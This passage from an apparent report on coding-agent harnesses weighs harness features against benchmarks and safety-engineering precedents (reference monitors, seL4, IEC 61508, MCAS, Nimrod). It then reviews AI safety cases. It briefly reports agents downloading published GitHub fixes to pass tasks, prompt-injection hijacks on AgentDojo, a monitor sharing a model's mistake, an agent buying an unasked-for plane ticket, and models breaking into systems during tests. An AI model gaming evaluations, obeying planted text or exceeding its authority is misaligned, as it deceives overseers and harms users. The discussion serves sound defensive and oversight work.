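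Features may also stop helping as models improve. Bowne-Anderson reports that Nicolay Gerold, an engineer at the coding-agent company Amp Code, calls this the "Kirby effect", presumably after the video-game character who swallows enemies and gains their abilities. Gerold argues that each part of a harness is built on the assumption that the model can't do something by itself, so the part is no longer needed once the model can. Amp, for example, removed its separate planning mode when models began to reliably obey an instruction to plan without editing.

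Some evidence suggests that stronger models gain less from a harness. Lin and colleagues' harness added 5 to 10 points to three weaker models from other companies, and 2 to 7 points to GPT-5.4, depending on how much it reasoned. Liu and Han also cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one harness, which found no significant gain with a fixed model while token use nearly doubled. Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness, but found that within the Claude family, the strongest model gained the most on harder questions. GPT-6.2 Astra also gains 30 points from its adapted harness. Preserved reasoning may stay useful longer than a planning mode because it keeps the harness from discarding the model's work, rather than making up for something the model can't do.

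Capability also depends on how well the harness suits the model, and a vendor's own harness isn't always the best match. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), DeepSeek's model scored 4.4 points higher in DeepSeek's harness than in a neutral one, while the GLM model scored 6.8 points lower in its vendor's harness, ZCode. Liu and Han note that ZCode's vendor advertises a 2.4-point gain over Claude Code.

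Sometimes the mismatch is a single detail. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses Liu and Han tested. This is probably because Claude Code asked the model to continue when a reply reached its maximum length, and OpenCode didn't. Liu and Han also cite a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to a benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Before crediting a large gain to one harness's design, it is worth checking that the other harness was working properly.

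The objection to requiring operators to understand the whole system is therefore weak for routine bug fixing with a current model, because a harness small enough to understand performs about as well as a large one. The objection is stronger for long, unfamiliar tasks, but even there the studies attribute the gains to a few features, mostly for memory, and give no reason to think an agent needs everything in a large harness.

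### What the scores leave out

These results do not show that an organisation can safely run the hundred-line agent. Arjmandi switched off the vendors' approval and sandbox features and ran each agent in its own virtual machine, so that every harness faced the same limits. Liu and Han put each attempt in a container and blocked the internet. These were sensible ways to measure capability, but because the researchers supplied the protection themselves, the results do not reflect how good a harness's own sandbox was.

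A protective limit can even lower a score for good reasons. Liu and Han blocked internet access because, in early runs, agents downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts. With access, the agents would probably have scored higher, but the score would have been a worse measure of their ability to fix bugs.

*Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) measured success and safety separately. Removing the step that approves the agent's code left task completion at 80%, but the policy safety rate fell from 95% to 90%. All the published rates are multiples of five, so the difference may be a single task. Still, the completion rate alone would have shown no effect from the approval step.

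An overall score also doesn't show how an agent fails. In one set of cases in *From Evidence to Action*, GLM failed about two-thirds of the time in both harnesses. Almost all its failures in ZCode came from acting too early, while more than half of those in the neutral harness came from not acting at all. An agent that can issue refunds might pay the wrong customer by acting too early, or leave a customer waiting by not acting.

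Bowne-Anderson describes Maven Assistant, an agent that helps members of a women's health service with appointments and information, and says most of the work on its harness went into safeguards. When the agent first reached outside users, every conversation ended after a single turn, so it hardly needed compaction. The application supplies the user's identity instead of asking the model for it, which should make it harder for the agent to look up the wrong person. Checks for off-topic requests and attempted manipulation run before the main agent and return a fixed reply. If someone mentions self-harm, the harness transfers them to human support. A team that removed every part of this harness that didn't raise a benchmark score might remove all three safeguards.

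Protective features make a harness more complex. In Codex, for example, somebody has to understand how the command rules, reviewer and sandbox fit together, and the sandbox works differently on each of three operating systems.

However, a feature that adds code can reduce what the operator has to keep in mind. A sandbox without network access is complicated inside, but the operator no longer has to check every shell command for a way to send data out. In the four-state agent, one extra rule against background edits halved the number of states the operator had to track. An approval mode usually has the opposite effect, because the operator has to know which mode the agent is in and what that mode covers. A team simplifying the protective part of a harness should therefore try to reduce how much the operator must remember, even if the code gets longer.

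### How to judge one feature

For each feature, the team can ask three questions, starting with protection so that a poor score doesn't settle the matter too early.

1. Does a claim in the safety case depend on it? If so, the feature stays until something else supports that claim, whatever it does to the score.
2. How much does it help on the team's own tasks? The team runs the agent with and without the feature, using the same model and settings, and repeats both runs. If the feature makes no more difference than a repeat does, the gain is unproven.
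3. What does it interact with? The team lists the rows of the inventory that the feature reads or changes, and any new state that the operator would have to track.

A feature with no protective role and no proven gain should be removed. A feature with a proven gain and many interactions can stay as long as someone is responsible for understanding and testing those interactions.

The second question is hard to answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that removing a skill also shortens the prompt, so the agent may improve simply because it has less to read. The answer also holds only for the configuration that the team tested, and a new model can change it. Small tests also miss real differences. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks detects a 13-point difference only about half the time, and that reliably detecting a 5-point difference takes about 445 tasks.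 Few teams have that many. But a gain too small for a team to notice in its own work is a poor reason to keep a feature that nobody understands.

The parcel company might reach these judgements:

| Feature | Does a safety claim depend on it? | Gain in fixing billing bugs | Main interactions | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Yes: commands can't reach the network | None expected | Every shell command | Keep |
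| Compaction | No, and it can lose instructions | Probably small, since most bugs are short jobs | The whole prompt | Keep, but start a new session for each bug |
| Saved notes | No | Unknown | Every later prompt | Switch off unless a test shows a gain |
| Subagents | No, unless one reviews another's work | Unknown | Permissions, the sandbox, the operator's view | Switch off unless a test shows a gain |
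| Ticket replies | No | None | Customers' text, the database, the outside world | Move to a separate agent without database access |

The last decision closes the path through which customers' addresses could leak, and the agent still fixes bugs as well as before. But the company would lose the convenience of having one agent look up a customer's record and answer the ticket, and no coding benchmark measures that convenience. The managers would have to decide whether it justifies having someone check every reply.

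## What established safety and security engineering requires

None of the established rules for aircraft, reactors and military computers requires operators to understand the whole system. Most require developers and independent assessors to understand a small part of it deeply, and operators to understand how the system behaves. The reasons vary between fields, and some apply to agents much better than others.

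### A mechanism small enough to check

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, even if some of them wrote their own programs and were hostile. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed building such systems around a reference monitor. This is a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program with a list of what its user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

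1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. It always runs.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson argued that without the third requirement, nobody can know that the mechanism works correctly in every case, so there is no basis for certifying the system.

The hook that protected .env fails the second requirement because a shell command never triggers it, while a file permission meets that requirement. Under Anderson's rule, programs that run without the check count as part of the security mechanism and must meet the other two requirements themselves. The parcel company's database and ticket tools run outside the sandbox, so they belong to the mechanism, but the company can't fully read either of them.

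Anderson's example of a system that failed was GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when acting on a user's behalf. The operating system could not itself serve as the reference monitor because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to analyse completely. More than half of the coding agents that Barbaste and colleagues compared are larger than that.

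Anderson thought a narrower system could be secure on the same kind of machine if users could only send queries to a database and every query passed through the monitor. An agent whose only tool looks up records is a bit like that. An agent with a shell can write and run any program, and Anderson said no commercial system of the time could handle that case.

The Department of Defense (1985) criteria, known as the Orange Book, turned these ideas into grades for products. The Orange Book introduced many engineers to the term "trusted computing base" (here, "trusted base"), which means the parts that must work correctly for the security policy to hold, whatever the rest of the system does. For class B3, the trusted base must meet Anderson's three requirements. Developers must exclude from it any code that isn't essential to enforcing the policy and put significant effort into simplifying what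 remains. The policy also depends on administrators entering the right settings, such as each user's clearance, so they need to know what the settings mean but not how the code uses them.

The Orange Book's successor, the Common Criteria (2022), is an international standard with seven levels of assurance. The top two require the product's security functions to have "minimally complex internals". The developer chooses and justifies a measure of complexity, and an independent evaluator then analyses the internal structure of all the security functions. The standard does not limit the number of lines of code. The reason for requiring minimal complexity, according to an older edition quoted in BSI's *Guide for the Transition from CC v2.3 to CC v3.1 for ADV* (2008), is that people are more likely to comprehend the design when the code is less complex.

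According to the Common Criteria (2012), the developer must make all the code for the security functions available, but even the evaluator doesn't have to read every line, because doing so is probably impractical and probably gives no more assurance than reading well-chosen samples. The developer can require the evaluator to read the code on the developer's premises. If the developer ships deliberately scrambled code, the evaluator must have access to a readable version. A harness vendor could therefore keep its source private and still let an assessor study it.

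Users get written guidance at every level. A product that is too complex for the top levels can still earn a lower one, so it is up to the buyer to refuse products below a certain level. According to the standard, level 4 is the highest that is likely to be affordable for an existing product line.

### What it cost to check a kernel almost completely

A kernel is the core of an operating system, which controls access to memory and devices. seL4 is a very small kernel, and its developers proved mathematically that its code does what its specification describes. When they published the proof in 2009, the kernel had about 8,700 lines of C. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and had taken about 20 person-years, including work on tools that later projects could reuse. At that rate, roughly four hours per line of code, the 1.1 million lines of Codex would take about 2,500 person-years.

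Ordinary use and an early conversion to another processor had uncovered 16 defects in seL4's C code, and the proof uncovered another 144. The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a small amount of assembly code were correct. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) describes later proofs that extend to the binary code that the processor runs. Heiser (2026) still considers seL4's verification unrivalled in breadth and depth, subject to its assumptions.

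AI has since made proofs like this far cheaper. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how two people used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small operating system kernel written for teaching. It took 102 days and 6,058 prompts, most of them like "finish the consoleintr proof". The agents made about 500,000 tool calls. The subscriptions cost less than $3,000, plus the rent of several virtual machines. Even if both people worked full time, the project took well under one person-year. The comparison with seL4 is loose, because the kernels and the proved properties differ and the newer project could build on two decades of better tools. But those tools alone would hardly explain a gap this large.

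Proofs now take less work to produce, but having a proof is not the same as understanding the system. A program called a proof checker accepts or rejects each step mechanically, so nobody has to follow the argument. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026), a small model running locally proved 51.67% of 660 theorems from the seL4 project. The paper warns that people may find AI-written proofs hard to follow. An organisation could now own a kernel that is almost certainly correct but that nobody understands in detail.

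Someone still has to understand what the proof establishes. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes a proof as "only as trustworthy as the specification it establishes". In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had a coding agent write 77,700 lines of security software and prove 49,280 conditions about it. Supervising the agent cost 20 to 40 times less than verifying the code by hand, but several critical defects escaped the proofs. Similarly, someone could prove that the .env hook does exactly what its specification describes even if the specification leaves out the shell command.

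Researchers have also run agents on seL4. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026), each agent and tool runs in its own isolated compartment, and the kernel enforces which tools an agent can use and which other agents it can hand work to. On AgentDojo, a test that uses planted text to try to hijack agents, successful attacks fell from 48% to 7%, and the agents still completed their tasks. The kernel blocked most attacks even when the attacker controlled the agent's code.

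This is probably the closest anyone has come to applying Anderson's design to agents. An assessor can work out what a whole team of agents can do from the specification the kernel enforces, without reading any agent's harness. For the parcel company, that specification would show whether any agent could reach both the customer database and the ticket tool, but not whether a permitted reply contained the wrong customer's address. Some attacks also still succeeded.

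Most agents run on Linux, macOS or Windows instead. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, so a sandbox that relies on it doesn't meet Anderson's third requirement. A team can reasonably trust that sandbox because many people have attacked and repaired Linux over the years, but that is a different argument from saying somebody has checked it completely. The safety case should state which argument it uses.

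### Parts whose failures nobody fully knows

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as a device that shuts a valve when the pressure gets too high. It requires more protection around parts whose failures people understand less well, but it has no general rule that people must understand every part.

A part is Type A if engineers know all the ways its components can fail, can completely determine how the part behaves when a component fails, and have dependable failure data. Otherwise it is Type B. Simple mechanical parts are often Type A, while a microprocessor is normally Type B.

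The standard also asks how many of a part's failures leave the safety function working or give themselves away. The safe failure fraction is

(safe failures + dangerous failures that a self-test detects) / all failures.

If 50 of every 100 failures are safe, 30 are dangerous but detected, and 20 are dangerous and undetected, the fraction is 80%. The table below combines two tables from the 2010 edition and gives the highest safety integrity level (SIL) a design can claim. SIL 4 is the most demanding. "Spare" is the number of faults the design can suffer and still do its job.

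| Safe failure fraction | Type A with 0, 1 or 2 spare | Type B with 0, 1 or 2 spare |
|---|---|---|
| Under 60% | SIL 1, 2, 3 | Not allowed, SIL 1, 2 |
| 60% to under 90% | SIL 2, 3, 4 | SIL 1, 2, 3 |
| 90% to under 99% | SIL 3, 4, 4 | SIL 2, 3, 4 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3, 4, 4 | SIL 3, 4, 4 |

For the part with a fraction of 80%, a designer who needs SIL 2 can use a single Type A part but must duplicate a Type B part. In the last row the difference disappears. If nearly all failures are harmless or detected, it no longer matters that engineers can't say in advance exactly what the failures will be. (The 2010 edition has another route based on field experience, with its own rules.)

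A language model would be an extreme Type B part, but the table does not directly support adding a second model to check the first. The table covers random hardware faults, which tend to occur in separate components at different times. A design error is in every copy, and IEC 61508 deals with design errors through separate requirements on how people develop the hardware and software.

If two independent checks each miss one dangerous action in 100, both will miss about one in 10,000. If they always miss the same actions, the second check adds nothing. Two models from the same vendor, reading the same misleading text, could easily miss most of the same actions. The monitor that read Claude Mythos 5's reasoning and shared its mistake is an example. An ordinary file permission is a better second barrier because it shares no weakness with the model.

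A reactor's protection system usually has several redundant channels, but if they all run the same software, one bug can disable them together. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore requires applicants to analyse what would happen if that software failed, and to show that something different, such as separate equipment or an operator with enough time to act, could handle the failure.

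The NRC's guidance, Branch Technical Position 7-19, describes some exceptions, including one for a device simple enough to test exhaustively. In the 2012 revision, this meant testing every possible combination of inputs and every possible sequence of internal states, and checking every output. An applicant who does this can leave software failure in that device out of the rest of the analysis.

Very few devices qualify. Sixteen on/off inputs make 65,536 combinations, which a test machine can try in minutes, but 40 inputs make about a trillion. Each bit of memory can double the number of states. The permission logic of the four-state agent described earlier could qualify if it is a separate piece of code. No language model could, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 different ten-token prompts. Teams therefore have a practical reason to move a safety decision out of the prompt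 and into a few lines of code, which somebody might be able to test completely.

### What aviation asks of pilots and of programmers

The 2013 US rule on cockpit equipment, 14 CFR 25.1302, comes close to defining behavioural understanding. The manufacturer must show that trained crews can safely do every task the equipment is meant for, using it alone and together with the other equipment on board. Equipment behaviour that matters to operating the aircraft must be "predictable and unambiguous", and the design must let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. Crews must also be able to see the effects of their actions when safety requires it.

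The rule puts the burden on the designer. If trained crews can't predict what the equipment will do, the equipment counts as faulty, and the manufacturer can't simply tell them to study harder. The four-state agent would fail the rule, since its Ask mode sometimes allows edits without asking. Formally comparing a machine with its operator's beliefs about it can reveal such faults, and manufacturers also look for them by putting crews in simulators.

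The people who must understand an aircraft's code work for the manufacturer and its suppliers, and pilots never see it. These developers follow DO-178C, a standard that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts as a way to show that software meets its rules. The amount of evidence required depends on the worst result of a failure. Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, has 71 objectives, while Level D, for minor effects, has 26. At the higher levels, developers trace each piece of code to a requirement, and they have to explain or remove any code that no requirement calls for.

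For Level A, tests must also show that every condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose a harness runs a command if it is on the allowed list and either the sandbox is on or a person has approved it. Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

| On the allowed list | Sandbox on | Person approved | Runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
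| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Comparing the first and second rows shows the effect of the list, comparing the first and third shows the effect of the sandbox, and comparing the third and fourth shows the effect of approval. Level C, two steps lower, requires only that tests run every statement or that developers account for any statements the tests miss. On average, the agents' tests in Xiong and colleagues' study fell far short of even this requirement.

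### A control function that pilots didn't know about

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines, mounted further forward on the wing, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added a function called MCAS. If the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. It used only one of the aircraft's two sensors for measuring that angle.

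The US House transportation committee's 2020 report on the aircraft describes why pilots didn't know about this. In March 2016 Boeing asked the FAA to approve leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual and training, arguing that pilots would rarely encounter it, and the FAA agreed. Boeing had meanwhile extended MCAS to lower speeds and made it much stronger. The FAA group that set the training requirements didn't know about these changes, and in a 2021 settlement Boeing admitted that its employees had deceived the group.

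On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The pilots countered it more than twenty times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The Indonesian investigators listed contributing factors including MCAS's reliance on one sensor and the lack of any guidance on MCAS in the manuals and training.

The previous day, a different crew, with a third pilot travelling as a passenger in the cockpit, had flown the same aircraft with the same fault. They hadn't heard of MCAS either, but they switched off the electric motor that moves the tail, a step in an existing emergency procedure, and landed safely. So a crew could survive without knowing about MCAS if they recognised the symptoms and chose the right procedure. Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that crews would do this within seconds, but the US National Transportation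 Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests of that assumption had left out the sensor fault and the many alarms that came with it.

After the crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded airlines of the procedure, and Boeing told them about MCAS. This didn't prevent a second crash. On 10 March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 faced the same fault and did switch off the electric motor, but at that speed they couldn't move the tail by hand. The flight data suggest they then restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

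Before the FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, it required changes to the aircraft and to pilot training. MCAS now compares two sensors and stays off if their readings disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the controls. Pilots learn about it and practise in a simulator. That December, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to give the FAA the design details and failure modes of any system that can change an aircraft's path without a command from the crew. The flight manuals must describe how such a system operates and what to do if it malfunctions.

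The Lion Air pilots lacked a page's worth of information about MCAS: that it existed, when it acted, what it looked like from the cockpit and how to stop it. Nobody proposed that pilots should read its code, which wasn't at fault because it did what Boeing had specified. An agent's operator could use a similar page for every harness feature that acts without a request, such as the Codex background agent whose notes enter later prompts. But the Ethiopian crash is evidence that such a page isn't enough when a feature is badly designed and needs to be redesigned.

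### A safety case that nobody could use

The Royal Air Force already had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft when one of them, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The Nimrod Review, an independent inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded in 2009 that the most likely cause was escaped fuel reaching a very hot air pipe next to a fuel tank. Engineers had created the danger in stages over decades by fitting the pipe, then a cooling system that kept it hot for longer, then permanent equipment for refuelling in the air.

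BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the safety case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as the independent adviser. The safety case was meant to find dangers like this one. The Review found that BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified" when it handed over the work, and that the Ministry and QinetiQ still signed it off. Everyone involved tended to assume that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some thirty years. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

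The Review also harshly criticized safety cases in general as too long, full of obscure language, routinely outsourced, and written with little input from the people who used the equipment. It recommended that future safety cases be succinct, written in-house, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents.

This adds something the technical standards mostly leave out. A safety case can assign every part of a system to somebody and still fail because the person who accepts the risk can't follow the case. At the parcel company, that person is probably a manager who will never read a hook. Paying a consultant to write 300 pages about Codex would satisfy almost any requirement to document understanding, but it might make the manager less likely to hear about the path from the tickets to the database.

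### How well the pattern holds

| Precedent | What developers and assessors must understand | What operators must understand | How they show it | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book, class B3 | The whole trusted base | The settings they enter | Analysis and tests | A lower class |
| Common Criteria, top two levels | The structure of all the security functions | The guidance for their role | The developer's justification and an evaluator's analysis | A lower level |
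| IEC 61508 | How each part can fail | What their duties require | Failure analysis and data | More redundancy or better fault detection |
| NRC guidance on simple devices | Every state of the device | See below | Exhaustive tests | The full analysis of a software failure |
| Aviation rules | The requirements, and the code that meets them | What the equipment does and how to intervene | Reviews, tests, and trials with crews | No approval |
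| Nimrod Review | The main hazards and the argument | The same, because they help to write the case | A short case that its users can follow | Hazards stay hidden |

The table mostly supports a division of labour in which developers and assessors understand a small trusted base deeply, operators understand how the system behaves, and extra protection is added where understanding is missing. IEC 61508 is the clearest example of extra protection. The Common Criteria are a weaker example, because a product that misses the top levels gets a lower grade but no additional barrier.

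US nuclear reactor operators must understand much more than what the controls do. To get a licence, they must pass an exam that covers the design of the control and safety systems, including their interlocks and failure modes (10 CFR 55.41). This is probably because the plant's safety may depend on operators diagnosing a fault that no procedure covers. The exam doesn't require them to understand everything, such as the protection system's source code, but it shows that "behavioural" understanding isn't enough when the safety case relies on operators to work out what has gone wrong.

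Understanding the parts also doesn't guarantee understanding the whole. In a keynote at the seL4 Summit (2026), Anjana Rajan argued that every component can behave exactly as proven while the system remains unpredictable. The Nimrod's three modifications are a good example from before the age of software.

Committees wrote these rules from experience and negotiation, often after accidents. Nobody ran a trial comparing airlines that gave their pilots the source code with airlines that didn't. The rules show what careful people found workable, and the accidents show some ways in which neglecting the rules can kill people, but neither can show that the division of labour is the best one.

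The comparison with agents is strongest for the reference monitor. Anderson assumed that the programs under control might do anything, including deliberate harm, so a model's unpredictability makes little difference to his argument. The comparison is weaker for aviation. Engineers can make a harness's permission modes "predictable and unambiguous", but they cannot yet do the same for the model's choice of what to write in a file. An agent will therefore fail that test if it is applied to everything the agent does.

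Airline pilots train for each type of aircraft and return to the simulator regularly, whereas a developer can install a coding agent and start using it within minutes. Pilots can manage with limited technical knowledge because of that training. A safety case that requires equally little knowledge of an agent's operators would also have to require similar training, or else rely less on operators.

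Agent systems may differ most from conventionally evaluated products in how fast they change. Under the Common Criteria, any change to a product after its release leaves it unevaluated, although some of the earlier evidence may still apply. Claude Code's version number rose by 116 between July and mid-November 2026, and no evaluator could repeat a full analysis that often. A small trusted base outside the harness, such as a file permission or a separate user account, can stay the same through all these updates. That stability may be a better reason to build one than the fact that people can understand it.

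## What AI safety cases and laws ask for today

Aviation and nuclear power had decades to work out what each person involved must understand, but researchers began publishing detailed proposals for advanced AI safety cases only in 2024. Most of their examples are still sketches for hypothetical systems. They usually concern an AI company's model and the catastrophes it might cause, so little in them is written for a company that only runs a coding agent. The leading examples contain no claim that the people running an agent understand its harness, and the main AI laws don't require them to understand it.

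### The frameworks of 2024

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework that much later work builds on. It covers an "AI macrosystem", meaning the models, other software and people needed for safe operation, such as contractors who review flagged outputs. The developer describes how the macrosystem is configured, possibly including how the models are scaffolded. Evaluators must understand this configuration before they consider any argument about it. The framework therefore requires evaluators, rather than operators, to understand the harness to some depth.

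The developer then divides the macrosystem into subsystems and argues that none of them could cause a catastrophe, alone or by interacting with others. If the parcel company followed this method, it would have to consider how the ticket tool and the customer database interact, which is where its leak occurred.

The framework sorts arguments for safety into four kinds:

- **Inability:** the AI couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
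- **Control:** it couldn't do so given the safeguards around it.
- **Trustworthiness:** it could, but it reliably behaves as intended.
- **Deference:** credible AI advisers judge that it is safe.

A claim about operators' understanding would fit most naturally in control arguments, which depend on the software and people around the model, but the published sketches mostly rely on tests of whether the safeguards work. Arguments based on deference to AI systems are almost the opposite of a comprehension requirement. In *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases*, a collection of researchers' views, Joshua Clymer describes a chain in which people trust one AI system to vouch for a more capable one, which vouches for the next. If the chain started correctly, nobody would have to understand directly why the last system was safe.

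Developers can also give each claim a probability and combine them using the rule P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B). Suppose the parcel company is 99% sure that the tracker will hold a dangerous reply as a draft, and 80% sure that the developer who sees it will recognise the danger. The chance that both happen is 0.80 × 0.99, or about 79%. If the company leaves out the second claim, its safety case will show 99%, which assumes that the developer always recognises the danger.

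*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) asks for a detailed specification of the system and a list of the changes that would require a new safety case. Its sample case allows for a year of expected improvements in scaffolding and prompting, after which the developer has to write a new case. This sensibly accounts for harnesses that make a model more capable. But an update that changed which commands need approval might not add any capability, and so might not count against the allowance.

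### Templates from the UK's AI Security Institute

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), which AISI researchers co-wrote, is a template for arguing that a model can't give serious help with cyberattacks. The developer first picks a way the model might cause harm, such as helping a technical non-expert find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer then chooses test tasks that stand in for the real tasks and shows that the model doesn't raise the non-expert's performance to the next level of skill.

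Testers consider the harness because attackers can build one too. For the most demanding threats, testers give the model tools, such as a web browser, and the best scaffolding they can find, so that a poor harness doesn't make the model seem harmless. Because the test is concerned with the best harness an attacker might build, nobody has to understand the one used in any particular deployment. Safety cases can no longer argue that the strongest models are harmless even with a good harness, since some of them broke into real organisations' systems during tests in 2026.

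Once a model has dangerous abilities, the developer has to show that its safeguards work. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, which also has AISI co-authors, explain how a developer could do this with a number:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests.
2. A red team, paid to act as attackers, tries to get the AI to fulfil them. The developer records how many each member gets through and how long it takes.
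3. A mathematical model combines these times with estimates of how much effort real attackers would spend, and calculates how much the AI adds to the risk.
4. The developer repeats the tests after release and acts before the estimate crosses a fixed threshold.

Two of the supporting claims are about people. The first is that red-team members are, on average, more competent than the novice attackers they stand in for. The second is that the developer will correct a growing problem within a set time, such as a month. A claim that operators know what Ask mode protects would have much the same form as the first, so comprehension requirements wouldn't need a new kind of safety case. This example doesn't need such a claim because the customer doesn't operate its safeguards, which include refusals, automatic filters and account bans.

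AISI's 2024 remark that staff might need "appropriate knowledge and training" comes closer to requiring comprehension. Feakins and colleagues read a later paper by Hilton and others as implying that arguments about training and organisational culture matter only for less capable systems. They suggest that the opposite may be true, because a well-run organisation matters more when the system is more capable and opaque. That seems right for agents, since operators have more to misjudge when an agent is more capable.

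### What the developers' own documents cover

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have committed to writing safety cases when their models reach certain levels of risk. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. Until tests show that a model has a dangerous capability, the developer can argue that the model lacks it. After that, the developer has to argue that its mitigations, including security measures against theft of the model, prevent misuse. Neither argument depends on how well a customer understands an agent built on the model.

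The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is also organised around a model's dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them. Anthropic now publishes risk reports, the first of which ran to 104 pages, but these too are about catastrophic risks. An agent that sends one customer another customer's address would be out of scope.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), written for people who use agents, says more about the harness. It divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment, using "harness" more narrowly to mean the instructions and guardrails. It warns that attackers can exploit a well-trained model through a badly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment, and urges customers to think carefully about what they connect and permit. But it doesn't say how customers can tell whether they understand these choices.

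Anthropic also acknowledges that repeated approval requests lead some users to stop paying attention. Claude Code therefore has a mode that shows the whole plan for approval before the agent starts, which gives users less to follow. Subagents make work harder to follow because it no longer appears as a single thread of actions. Anthropic says it is still exploring how users can understand and steer such work.

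*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, considers who should be responsible for an agent. In its example, a user outside Japan asks an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The model's developer could have made it more reliable, the company that built the agent could have required approval for purchases, and the user could have declined to let it buy things. Even the airline could have asked for a human's consent. Each can blame the others, and the one who ends up responsible may have had no reasonable way to prevent the mistake. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every direct harm, and they propose agreeing in advance on what each party should do. Such an agreement could include a comprehension requirement,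 provided that each party had to understand only what it could find out.

### Two objections to these safety cases

Feakins and colleagues object that developers make the safety case for an AI system mainly at deployment, by showing that tests have found nothing unacceptable. In other industries, the case begins with the first design decisions and continues until the system is retired. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers reduced the dangers throughout its development, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence.

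The objection is a fair criticism of Clymer and colleagues' 2024 framework, which explicitly focuses on deployment decisions, although it also recommends that auditors keep checking the case and withdraw approval if it stops holding. The objection applies less to Buhl and colleagues, who describe a safety case as a living document that the developer starts during design and updates after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this description but find it too brief. In the 2025 misuse example, testing also continues throughout deployment. The most neglected period is therefore the one before release, when someone could still redesign a confusing permission mode instead of training people to cope with it.

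A long-lived safety case is harder to maintain for an agent because other companies keep changing parts of the agent. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that an application's owner often can't freeze the assessed configuration, since a vendor may update the underlying model without notice. The paper proposes software that updates the safety case after each design change or round of testing. That could keep the evidence current, but operators would still have an outdated understanding of the agent until somebody explained the changes to them.

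In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argues that AI companies should publish risk reports, which present the evidence on how dangerous their systems are, instead of safety cases. He argues that researchers who are told to write a safety case will start looking for reasons why a model is safe. The same bias could affect evidence about operators. If 3 out of 20 operators misjudged what Ask mode protects, a safety case might report a pass rate of 85%, while a risk report would probably begin with the three who were wrong and what they would have allowed.

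Clymer replies that thinking about safety cases has made his reasoning clearer, for example about faults that are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use. But he also prefers risk reports for now, because safety cases take more work and it is harder to win political support for them. A reader commenting on the Redwood Research post doubts that a different label would make companies disclose more.

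Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt's complaint is an old one. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case that merely confirms what everyone already assumed, and they think a proper case should include evidence about risks gathered throughout development. Haddon-Cave (2017) used the same term about the military's safety cases, and recalled that the Nimrod inquiry had recommended renaming them "Risk Cases". Feakins and colleagues say the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them.

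One compromise suggested in the online discussion of *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* is for a company to put its safety case inside a risk report that also criticises the case. This looks like the best option for claims about operators, whose mistakes are easy to leave out. But Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, and nobody has tested whether risk reports would work better.

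### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a comprehension requirement. It distinguishes the provider (roughly the vendor), who develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under their own name, from the deployer (roughly the operator), who uses it at work. The four rules in the table apply only to what the Act calls high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit.

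| Rule | Who has the duty | What it requires people to understand | The whole harness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Provider | Deployers can interpret the output and use the system appropriately | No |
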